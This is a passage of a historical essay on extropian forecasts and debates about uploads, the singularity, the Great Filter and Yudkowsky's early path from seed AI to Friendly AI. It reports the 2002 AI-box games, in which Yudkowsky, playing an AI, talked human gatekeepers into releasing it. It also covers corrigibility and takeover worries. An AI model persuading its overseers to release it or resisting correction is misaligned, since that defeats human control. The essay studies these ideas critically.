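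Bostrom treated software separately, arguing that the human cortex starts out fairly uniform and learns most of what it does. Scientists had rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, which then became sensitive to visual features. People who go blind early use their visual cortex to read Braille. If a few general learning rules produce all these abilities, researchers would only have to find those rules, not copy a hopelessly complicated inborn design. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that this would take about fifteen years, until 2012.

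Bostrom did not think researchers had found suitable learning rules yet. Engineers usually trained neural networks by backpropagation, which compares a network's output with the right answer and adjusts each connection according to its share of the error. He wrote that this worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and that the real world seldom provides right answers in enough detail. He had more hope for rules closer to those in the brain, such as strengthening the connections between neurons that fire together.

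In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its makers had trained its roughly 650,000 artificial neurons by backpropagation, using a large collection of labelled photographs and two graphics processors. Developers later avoided the shortage of right answers by training language models to predict the next word of existing text, which already contains the answer. Bostrom was right that a general learning rule could achieve a great deal, and his guess at the year was remarkably good, but he had almost ruled out backpropagation.

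He never claimed that the case he outlined covered all the evidence. In a March 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

### Copies and wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, a paper for issue 13 of *Extropy*, Robin Hanson (1994) considered what would follow if people learned to upload minds before they could build artificial ones. He predicted a sharp break with the past on economic grounds, because anyone could copy an upload quickly and cheaply.

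If a programmer earns $50 an hour, and running an equally good upload costs $1 an hour for the computer and electricity, whoever makes another copy gains $49 for every hour it works. People therefore keep making copies, which adds to the supply of programmers and lowers the wage, until it reaches $1 and copying is no longer profitable. High pay can't increase the number of human programmers nearly as fast, because each one takes more than twenty years to raise and train. If computers get cheaper, wages can fall even lower.

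Even if most uploads refused to live on such terms, wages would not stay up for long, because a single willing, skilled programmer could supply as many equally willing copies as the market wanted. Hanson therefore expected natural selection to shape human values again, favoring uploads who wanted copies of themselves and thought life worth living even when it was hard or short.

Hanson imagined some uploads living among tiny trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day, in a passage quoted in the philosophical essay *Pattern Identity*. He did not regard this future as a disaster. He expected total wealth to rise, and in *If Uploads Come First* he advised people to accept uploads, or at worst to tax them. But people who lived by their labour would lose their income unless they owned something else, and the tax would have to be collected from owners who could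 move their uploads elsewhere.

Uploads did not come first, but the argument about wages requires only that workers cost less to copy than they earn. It therefore also applies to artificial minds wherever they can replace people completely.

### The discussion of 1998

By 1998 extropians used "singularity" in so many senses that they were often arguing about different things. Hanson tried to fix this by focusing discussion on Vinge's version. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Moravec, Drexler, Good and Marvin Minsky were among those who did not. Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the debate on the extropians' list.

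In his own comment, Hanson disputed the idea that smarter machines would produce still smarter ones ever faster. Suppose an engineer needs a year to make itself 1 per cent smarter, and that this makes all its work 1 per cent faster. The second improvement takes 1/1.01 of a year, the third 1/1.01² and so on. Infinitely many improvements would then fit into 101 years, and intelligence would become infinite. But if each improvement also takes 2 per cent more work than the one before, because the engineer made the easy ones first, each step takes longer than the last and intelligence never becomes infinite.

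Hanson thought the second case was closer to experience. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and later years of study add less. Average IQ scores had risen at a steady rate for decades. Engineers had far better computers for designing chips, yet chips kept improving at the same rate because they became harder to design. He added that a cheaper way to do calculations raises output once but does not by itself permanently speed up economic growth.

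Max More doubted that progress would bring one sharp break, and concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He expected machines to reach human level eventually, but pointed out that human-level minds already existed, and human scientists had not yet made anything smarter than themselves. He argued that a fast mind would still have to wait for the results of its experiments, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies to change the world. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved.

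Vinge had claimed that people could know nothing about the world beyond the singularity, just as goldfish cannot understand people. Hanson answered that people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly and so can reason in general terms about minds very different from their own. Bostrom thought people might predict a good deal if they knew what a superintelligence valued. He wrote that it could have any goal, even turning the matter of the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one with that goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to bring about the singularity as soon as possible and had T-shirts with the date 2005 on them.

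Alexander Chislenko, who wrote for *Extropy*, distrusted extrapolations from growth curves. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Forecasters had been excited first by population growth and then by growth in energy use, and both had slowed. Next they took up expansion into space, but they turned to computers before it had time to slow.

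In reply, Vinge still expected a fast change but admitted that a slow one would be much safer. He said he might be proved wrong by what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold increase in power would then add the same amount of usefulness. He thought programming methods would show which future was coming. If programmers went on specifying every step, the counterpoint would probably hold. If they turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology, the singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems as they describe animals. Modern neural networks fit the second case, though they arrived some years later than he suggested. Their makers train them without specifying how they should work, then study them to find out.

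In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) told the list on 7 September that Vinge had mostly satisfied him about "unknowable", which left timing as the central issue. Nine days later Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He stressed in the same message that this left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. Hanson had wanted a close examination of one theory and complained that many people preferred to discuss their own, but Yudkowsky replied that he did not see the problem.

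Hanson and More were persuasive about the obstacles, but nobody in 1998 could measure how fast AI research would go once AI did some of it, which was the point in dispute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has now tried to measure this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. At this stage, the feedback that Good and Vinge described has more than offset the rising difficulty that Hanson expected. It has also taken months and years, as More predicted, rather than hours.

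### The forecasts of 1995

Three years before the debate, *Extropy* had published "Future Forecasts", a set of dated predictions. The seven forecasters were Drexler, More, Nick Szabo, FM-2030, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, Mark Miller of Xanadu and Stephen Bridge, who then ran Alcor. The questions included when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. When Maxwell Tabarrok compared the answers with events in 2023, Drexler's were the least accurate.

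| What Drexler expected by 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Complete molecular assemblers | Nobody has built one |
| Revival of cryonics patients | Nobody has revived one |
| Uploaded human minds | None. In 2024 researchers finished mapping the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons |
| A substantial share of the economy away from the Earth | Most space business consists of satellites that serve people on the ground |

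The other two forecasts have not come true either. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, is still the longest-lived person on record. No machine has reproduced itself on an asteroid, though a spacecraft brought back about 120 grams of material from the asteroid Bennu in 2023.

In 1986 Drexler expected a worldwide hypertext system within ten years, and the web arrived in five. His 1993 forecast in *Wired* did worse. Elon University records that he saw trends pointing to molecular-sized devices in about 2015, which would let a million supercomputers fit in a pocket. If assemblers and uploads arrive by 2056, he will have been wrong only by a factor of two, though that defence would excuse almost any forecast that has not come true yet.

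In late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for its new model. That model still fails most of the projects, so it is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but the period Vinge forecast does not end until 2030.

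In some respects AI has gone further than the sceptics of 1998 imagined. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in Hanson's discussion, suggested that people could learn the limits of a powerful AI by solving open problems about which calculations are feasible. In November 2026 AI systems solved one of these problems themselves by proving that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes the result.

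### What the curves left out

Moravec's curve predicted the timing of hardware progress well. In 2022 Nvidia sold a graphics card for about $1,600 that performed some 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second, close to his figure for a brain, although an arithmetic operation is not quite the same as one of his instructions.

The sum covers the computing power needed to run a finished mind, but not the computation needed to produce one. At Moravec's rate, a brain carries out about 6 × 10²² instructions in its first twenty years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 300 times as many, to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Developers also needed trillions of words of text, which were available only because people had spent thirty years filling the web. The Foresight Institute once asked whether the missing idea in AI might be discovered late, when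 the computing power to run a human mind was already cheap and plentiful. Researchers turned out to need far more computing power than that to make their ideas work.

Moravec also got the order wrong. He expected machine intelligence to progress from reptile to mammal to human, but AI learned to write essays and prove theorems before it could reliably tidy a kitchen. His view that perception is harder than reasoning has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, and visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

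Many forecasters who looked beyond trend curves were less accurate. The 2016 blog post *The coming AI phase change* put the median guess in polls of experts in the 2040s. Hanson had informally asked AI researchers about progress in their fields and concluded that human-level AI was still a couple of centuries away. Similarly, Bryce Space and Technology checked old long-term forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy and found that those based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Forecasters were as likely to name a date too late as too early.

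Assemblers and revived patients had no such trend, because the number of each had always been zero. Drexler and Merkle had calculated what physics allows, but such calculations don't give a date. Lifespan was rising by a few years per generation, so anyone who predicted indefinite lifespans had to assume that the trend would break. Open Philanthropy describes an expert panel's grading of forecasts from 1967. The panel rated many uses for lasers, which already existed, among the best forecasts and human hibernation among the worst. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a review of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's record, likewise rates his forecasts about software above those about hardware and biology, though some of the successes came years late.

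Money explains part of the difference. Bostrom noted that every step towards better AI pays for itself, since customers will buy slightly faster chips and slightly cleverer programs. A partly built assembler, by contrast, is useless. Writing for the Foresight Institute, McKendree suspected that many researchers would stay out of molecular nanotechnology until someone demonstrated a first working part, which left few people to make one.

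Extropians still exchange dated forecasts. In *The A.I. Futures Project*, Clark passes on a list in which AI cures ageing and uploads a human brain in late 2028, then builds Drexler's replicators in 2035. These forecasts depend on AI doing the research, so they will test More's objection that a fast mind must wait for its experiments. A cure for ageing would take a long time to confirm, because researchers would have to wait to see whether patients aged.

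## Expansion into space and the Great Filter, 1992 to 1999

While the forecasters in *Extropy* looked ahead a few decades, other extropians tried to work out what would happen over millions of years, once machines smarter than people could use the whole universe.

### Moravec's cyberspace

According to Elon University, Hans Moravec gave "Pigs in Cyberspace" as a speech to a library technology conference in Chicago in 1992. *Extropy* printed it in March 1993. Moravec (1992) starts by noting that human bodies evolved for life on Earth and do badly elsewhere. Machines had already travelled farther than people, and he expected them to take over space as they became more intelligent.

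At first the robots would spread outwards and use whatever they found. As undeveloped territory ran short, they would compete by making better use of the matter they already held, much as engineers had made computers more powerful by making their parts smaller. Moravec thought the robots would end up using nearly all of this matter for computation. The inhabited part of the universe would then be one enormous computer network, or cyberspace. He estimated how many people it could hold:

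1. A human mind fits into 10¹⁵ bits. A simulated body and surroundings take a thousand times as much, so each person needs 10¹⁸ bits and a city of a million people needs 10²⁴.
2. The solar system contains about 10⁵⁶ atoms. If every hundred atoms store one bit, it can hold 10³⁰ cities.
3. With 10¹¹ stars in a galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies, the visible universe has room for 10⁵² cities. (Moravec's text gives 10⁵¹, which is a slip.)

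This calculation includes only storage. More than 99 per cent of the solar system's atoms are in the sun, so the machines would have to take it apart and would then need another source of energy to run the cities.

Uploaded people could live in this network, but Moravec did not expect them to prosper. Every mind would have to earn its memory and computing time by trade, and a human mind would need a simulated body to stay sane, which would use a lot of computing. He compared an upload to someone in a deep-diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, uploads would abandon their simulated bodies and then buy faster replacements for parts of their thinking, until nothing human was left. Hanson described similar competition a year later, but his uploads kept their human minds.

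Moravec also thought that these superminds would occasionally remember the human past, as people occasionally think about a particular bacterium. A powerful enough mind could remember a person in such detail that the person would be alive again in the memory. Even if the superminds spent almost none of their effort on this, they would replay human history many times. Moravec concluded that the present moment is almost certainly one of the replays.

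If a moment has 999 replays and one original, someone living through it has one chance in a thousand of being in the original. But Moravec gave no evidence that superminds would want to replay anything. They would also lack most of the information, since Merkle had pointed out that a cremated body leaves nothing to recover. Moravec accepted that many replays would be partly or wholly invented. Bostrom later made the argument more careful in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) by allowing that almost all civilisations might die out before they could run such simulations, or that almost none might want to run them.

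### Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains

In 1999 Anders Sandberg, then a doctoral student in Stockholm, traced the "Jupiter brain" to Keith Henson's idea of turning Jupiter into computers that would run versions of Henson, and wrote that "in the future, 9 out of 10 people will be Keith."

Sandberg explained in a comment on his later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* that a Jupiter brain is a gigantic computer that houses either one vast mind or a society of them. He worked out the physics in a paper whose abstract Hanson (1999) sent to the list in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*. One of his designs, Zeus, was a planet-sized ball of diamond-like material in which the connections between processors took up more than 99.9 per cent of the volume.

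Robert Bradbury, who ran a company that studied ageing, thought Jupiter brains were obsolete, because something the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all of a star's power. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, proposed surrounding the star with layers of computers, nested like Russian dolls, with each layer running on the waste heat of the one inside it. He called the result a Matrioshka brain, because he thought an idea needs "a cool name" to become popular, and estimated that it could do at least 1,000 trillion times as much thinking as the human population. Henson admitted in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* that he had long had misgivings about such very large structures.

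All these plans assume the functionalist view that minds can run on any suitable hardware, which is partly an empirical claim and partly a philosophical one. Extropians also tended to assume that only physics would limit what advanced minds could build. When a subscriber asked whether superintelligences would keep searching forever for greater ones, Sandberg answered that the universe allows only so much memory, bandwidth and speed, and mentioned no other limit. The assumption that only physics matters is also empirical, and it could fail if such projects cost too much or nobody could agree to build them.

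Another empirical assumption is that whoever expands first will shape what follows, because early arrivals take the resources and latecomers have to deal with those already there. But the belief that more minds and more thought are better is a value judgement. Moravec's arithmetic cannot show that 10³⁰ cities are better than one, and someone who accepts all of the engineering may still prefer to leave Jupiter as it is.

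### An empty sky

On 7 August 1996 NASA announced that a meteorite from Mars might contain fossil microbes. *Was there once life on Mars?* (Rogers and McKim 1996) discusses the announcement. The next day, in *Mars life implications*, Hanson (1996) asked the list whether complex cells could really have evolved within a few hundred million years of the planets' cooling. On 9 August he announced "The Great Filter", a short paper he had written that morning. He then rewrote it so often that he had to apologise to the list, because any ten readers had probably read ten different versions (Hanson 1996).

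The September 1998 version of *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) argues that life tends to fill every niche it can reach. A few willing colonists would be enough to begin settling space, even if everyone else stayed home. People who preferred virtual worlds would also want more matter and energy to run them. Hanson thought humanity had a better than one in a thousand chance of starting an expansion within the next million years, and that the expansion would then spread at close to the speed of light.

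Astronomers should be able to see the results of such an expansion. Colonists might take whole planets apart or surround stars with solar collectors, which would change the starlight. But Jupiter and the asteroid belt look untouched, and astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies as dead matter. Hanson concluded that none of the roughly 10²² stars in the visible universe had produced an expansion early enough to be visible by now.

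He listed nine steps from dead matter to an expansion of this kind. The table gives each step an invented probability and applies the results to the roughly 10¹¹ stars in our galaxy.

| Step | Every step fairly easy | Life hard to start | Expansion hard to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The right star system | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2. Molecules that reproduce, such as RNA | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
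| 3. Simple single cells | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 4. Complex single cells | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 5. Sexual reproduction | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 6. Many-celled life | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 7. Tool-using animals with big brains | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 8. Humanity's present stage | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 9. Expansion into space | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
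| Expected civilisations at humanity's stage | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Expected expansions | 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If every step had one chance in ten, the galaxy should have produced about a hundred expansions. Even one would be hard to miss, yet none has been seen, so at least one step must be much less likely, or several somewhat less likely. Hanson called this obstacle, wherever it lies, the Great Filter. A silent galaxy is equally likely whether life is hard to start or expansion is hard to achieve, but humanity's chance of expanding is one in ten if the difficulty is starting life and one in a million if it is expansion.

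The filter has to be even stronger to account for the whole visible universe. Hanson thought eleven steps might be enough if each let through, on average, one case in a hundred, since that gives one success in 10²². He counted about nine difficult steps in biological evolution, plus finding the right planet and avoiding self-destruction.

Microbes on Mars would therefore be bad news for humanity. Suppose that exactly one of steps 2 to 9 is extremely unlikely, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The chance that it is the last step, which is still ahead of humanity, is one in eight. If life had arisen independently on Mars and reached the stage of simple cells, steps 2 and 3 would probably be easy, and the chance would rise to one in six. Fossils of many-celled animals would make steps 4 to 6 look easy as well and raise it to one in three. *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (Centauri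 Dreams, 2008) discusses an article in which Bostrom hoped, for this reason, that nobody would find life on Mars.

Hanson made an exception for life that had travelled between Earth and Mars, because it would show only that life had started once. Most researchers now think the features in the Martian meteorite formed without life.

### Five locks and other doubts

In August 1996 Bostrom wrote to the list that he thought tool-using intelligence had evolved too fast to be very unlikely. In the 1998 paper, Hanson used an example about locks to show that how quickly a step happened on Earth is a poor guide to how hard it was.

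A person has one hour to pick five locks in order. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the fourth and fifth locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, even though the fifth is ten times as hard, because anyone who needed ten hours for either lock ran out of time. Similarly, only planets where every step toward intelligent life happened in time have intelligent inhabitants, so life may have appeared early on Earth even if it almost never appears anywhere.

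It is harder to say what an advanced civilisation would do, or whether people would recognise the signs. Bostrom suggested that higher forms of life might expand in ways people cannot see. Hanson (1996) replied under the heading *The Great Filter* that some of them should still want the sun's energy and the Earth's raw materials. Bostrom then argued that new technology might make a society stable enough to suppress colonisation permanently. He also doubted that social science could predict the behaviour of beings who could alter their own motives.

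Hanson answered that if even one civilisation in a thousand escaped this fate, most of the filter would remain unexplained. This is a good reply if civilisations make their choices independently, but a single cause that stopped them all could account for the whole silence. Hanson added that someone could raise the same doubt about the conservation of energy. This second reply is much less convincing, because physicists have tested that law under a huge range of conditions, while social scientists have studied only one species.

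Very fast minds might also lose interest in space because journeys would seem endless to them. Sandberg replied in his post on Jupiter brains that a civilisation of fast minds could act slowly as a whole, so the universe would move at a convenient speed for it.

In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord challenged the practice of giving each step a single probability. Suppose the chance of life starting on a suitable planet is equally likely to be one in ten or one in 10⁴⁰. If we average the two, we expect a crowded universe, but there is still an even chance that it is almost empty. So an empty sky should not be very surprising, and the most likely explanation is that one of the early, poorly understood steps is hard. In 2021 Hanson and three colleagues proposed that expanding civilisations might exist but spread so fast that others see them only shortly before they arrive.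 Neither paper rules out a future disaster, but both make the absence of visible civilisations weaker evidence for one.

### "For an extropian, a truly terrifying prospect"

Hanson thought most of the filter probably lay in the early evolution of life and intelligence. John K. Clark (1996), who recommended the paper to two mailing lists, had the same hunch. But in September 1996 a subscriber called Hara Ra suggested that the filter might lie ahead, in ruthless AIs or a vicious form of grey goo. Hanson replied that humanity would then have only one chance in 10²⁰ of spreading through space, which he called "a truly terrifying prospect" for an extropian. If this was true, he wrote, people should become "obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios". He recommended *The End of the World* by the philosopher John Leslie for a list of such scenarios.

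Extropians believed that settling the stars was possible and that a few enthusiasts would be enough to start it. The lack of any sign of other civilisations therefore suggested to them that something must usually prevent expansion, either before civilisations appear or afterwards. People who thought that settling the stars was impossible had no reason to worry about this silence, because on their view nobody else could have done it either.

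For anyone who shared More's hope of "expanding into the universe and advancing without end", an early extinction would mean losing all the future lives in Moravec's cities as well as the people already alive.

In 1998 Hanson drew conclusions that were unusual for a contributor to *Extropy*. If the filter might lie ahead, he wrote, people might have to protect ecosystems even at "substantial expense to our economic growth rate". They might also need to be especially careful with physics experiments that could destroy the world, and build more refuges like Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, so that some people might survive a catastrophe.

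The lack of any sign of alien civilizations does not show which disaster to prepare for, and it gives little support to fears about AI in particular. Hanson later pointed out that machines that replaced their makers would presumably spread through space themselves, and astronomers see no sign of such machines either.

Bostrom had also asked whether precautions would help at all. If millions of similar civilisations had met the same fate, some had surely understood the danger and tried to avoid it. Hanson said the answer depended on how much of the filter remained. Doubling a one per cent chance of survival would be well worth the effort, but doubling a chance of one in 10²⁰ would make no practical difference. Bostrom wondered whether humanity should try something so absurd that no other civilisation would have thought of it, such as cutting off the right arm of every newborn child. Hanson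 replied that it would be very hard to persuade him.

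## Yudkowsky's change of mind about AI, 1996 to 2004

Two months after Hanson told the list that people might need to obsess over avoiding disasters, seventeen-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky announced two web pages in *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996). He thought they would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". One was a guide to enhancing human intelligence. The other, "Staring into the Singularity", offered "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life.

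Yudkowsky had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's book about cryonicists and other scientific dreamers, and he wanted to upload himself and explore the galaxy. Then he borrowed a book by Vernor Vinge from a library. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled reading in it that history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down, and thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

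### How fast a mind could improve itself

Yudkowsky's essay starts from the fact that computers double in power about every two years. He supposed that machines would match human brains in about 2035 and that some of them would then help design computers. The first doubling would take them two years, as it did people. They would then think twice as fast, so the second doubling would take one year, the third six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing power would become infinite within four years.

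In one of the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hanson called this the nearest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he disagreed with it. If progress depended on the total amount of thinking in the world, he argued, computers should have improved faster as the population grew. The population had tripled since 1930, and the doubling time had not changed to match. If progress depended only on the thinking of hardware engineers, hiring twice as many next year ought to halve the doubling time, which he doubted. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this led to exponential growth, but not why the growth should become explosive.

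Yudkowsky, who had turned nineteen a week earlier, replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate feedback and did not think it realistic. His hopes rested on what he called a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He thought that with a "Manhattan Project" to help him and as much computing power as a brain, he could build a mind with superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He gave his reason for expecting it: "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

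Yudkowsky thought AI had advanced through a few breakthroughs. One was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. Hanson answered that if a handful of insights were enough, somebody could write them on one page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good as the experts. Lenat himself had concluded that most of the breakthroughs had already been made, and had begun collecting huge numbers of everyday facts in a database called CYC. Hanson added that human culture had been improving itself for a long time, since each generation decides what to teach the next. Growth had sometimes sped up, he said, but this did not support the idea of "AI gods in a few weeks".

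Yudkowsky countered with new research that cast doubt on the idea that evolution works only through tiny mutations. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted later that month, Hanson repeated his point that a self-improving machine would make the easiest improvements first.

Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only participant willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky objected that Moravec and Drexler agreed with him, though they were not taking part. Vinge was taking part, and that same week he rated a "very hard takeoff", meaning an extremely sudden one, as the most likely outcome.

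Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly right about insights. The basic design of a language model fits on a few pages, but the model is useful only because training extracts a huge number of small facts from text, much like those Lenat's staff typed in by hand. The two men debated the question of speed again in 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

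### Why he expected it to be good

Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence built quickly because he was sure it would be good. When he was a child, adults often told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He disagreed, because he had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle about when to cooperate, to a chimpanzee. He later wrote of this reasoning, "Surely, then, superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality." The chimpanzee example shows that moral reasoning takes intelligence, but not that intelligence makes anyone want to be moral, since a confidence trickster also has to understand other people.

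By 1997 Yudkowsky had turned this conviction into what he considered a formal argument. His 2008 essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs it roughly as follows.

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none and all outcomes are equal.
2. If all outcomes are equal, no choice can be a mistake, so this case has no effect on what people should do. Suppose one action is worth 100 and another 50 if life has a meaning. If the chance of that is only 10 per cent, they are worth 10 and 5, and the first is still better.
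3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, although they do not know what it is.
4. Philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people should build a superintelligence to find it for them.
5. Any mind that discovers what it should do will do it.

On this view, anyone who feared that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity had to accept either that extinction was the right outcome or that nothing was right or wrong. In the second case, building the superintelligence could not be wrong either.

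The fifth step assumes that moral truths, if there are any, would compel every possible mind. The second step treats a universe without such truths as one in which nothing matters to anybody, but most people who thought life had no cosmic meaning would still prefer not to die. Yudkowsky also refused at the time to define intelligence, because he had seen other researchers choose a narrow definition, build something that met it and declare success. He later admitted in *My Best and Worst Mistake* that this refusal had allowed sloppy reasoning. If he had defined intelligence as skill at achieving goals, he would have had to ask where the goals came from.

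In a message of September 1998, Yudkowsky was still sure that the "Powers", his term for superintelligent beings, would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". He wrote that his commitment to the singularity would hardly change whether the probabilities involved were 0 or 90 per cent. He reasoned that humanity would die out eventually and might as well die giving birth to something greater. Yudkowsky writes in *Could Anything Be Right?* that in 1999 he thought morality might require human extinction, and that he saw no virtue in resisting if it did.

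In 2004 Yudkowsky recalled that other subscribers to the extropians' list had "bugged" him about his belief that a superintelligence would inevitably be benevolent, and said he would have been just as mistaken without them. Bostrom had taken the opposite view in the 1998 discussion, writing that a superintelligence could have any goal, even making park benches.

### Racing nanotechnology

On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) published *The Plan to Singularity*. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, and that a superintelligence could prevent this. He therefore thought a seed AI had to be ready before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. He set a target of 2010 but preferred 2005.

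Nobody could build such a mind alone, so Yudkowsky wanted to start with an AI that companies would pay for, one that understood code and could find programmers' mistakes. He compared human programmers to blind painters, since the brain has an area for vision but none for computer code. Volunteers would improve the AI's published source code, an industry would grow up around it, and a non-profit institute would pay for the seed AI. The institute would then run "the Last Program" on rented supercomputers, whose owners would ideally believe in the project or "turn a blind eye". Yudkowsky expected much of the public to object. He was prepared to evade regulations on AI and, if necessary, to move the work to Australia or China.

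Yudkowsky was right that AI would be very useful to programmers, but he expected this about twenty years too early. Nanotechnological weapons have not appeared, so the deadline that justified the hurry was false.

Under the plan, success meant at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. Many extropians distrusted such power. In his 1997 reply to Bostrom, Max More had all but ruled out a worldwide dictatorship. Hanson expected many AIs, and thought the designs that reproduced most would spread, as genes do. Sullivan thought superintelligence already existed in the market. He wrote that no single person understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them, and that people in Silicon Valley constantly form companies, dissolve them and recombine in new ones. He thought smarter participants would make this process more efficient without changing its nature.

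A company has to employ people and sell to them, which gives it some reason to keep them alive. A company made up entirely of AIs might not need people as workers or customers. Competition could stop any one AI from taking control, but it wouldn't ensure that any of the competitors cared about humanity.

### The institute and the first doubt

In September 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the extropians' list how the Extropy and Foresight institutes had begun, who had funded them and how they had found volunteers. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," he added. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Brian Atkins provided the initial money. By September Atkins was writing to the list as the institute's director, though this does not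 prove that he and Yudkowsky had met there.

That month Natasha Vita-More, an artist and Max More's wife, asked whether the institute meant to do research or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence."

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the organisation has been called since 2013, says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards AI more intelligent than people. In its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, it described its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Charities file these forms after the year they cover, so "Friendly" may have been added later.

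Yudkowsky's change of mind began with a concern about Atkins, who was paying for the project. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky remembers wondering in 2000 whether some people would want an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. By his own argument this preference did not count, because in that case nothing was right. But Atkins would presumably prefer to live, and Yudkowsky did not want to take money from someone who might regret giving it. He therefore began to work out how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality in case it found none by itself.

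Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for people as it grows more capable. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how to design one and how its psychology might differ from a human's. People resent orders partly because evolution gave them interests of their own, but an AI need not have any unless somebody builds them in. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its current goals as an estimate of the right ones and to accept corrections from its programmers as new information. This works only if the first version is already good enough to keep accepting corrections.

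By then Yudkowsky had his own mailing list, SL4, which began in February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised to rank views of the future by how startling they were. Subscribers could discuss superintelligence there without first defending the idea.

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether people could keep a superintelligence locked up, as Drexler had hoped they could and Vinge had doubted. He played the AI and tried to persuade a volunteer, by text alone, to let it out. He succeeded against Nathan Russell in March and against David McFadzean, who had managed the extropians' list, in July. Neither side published the conversations. Two games prove little about a real machine, but in both a human persuaded someone who had thought he could refuse.

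### Halt

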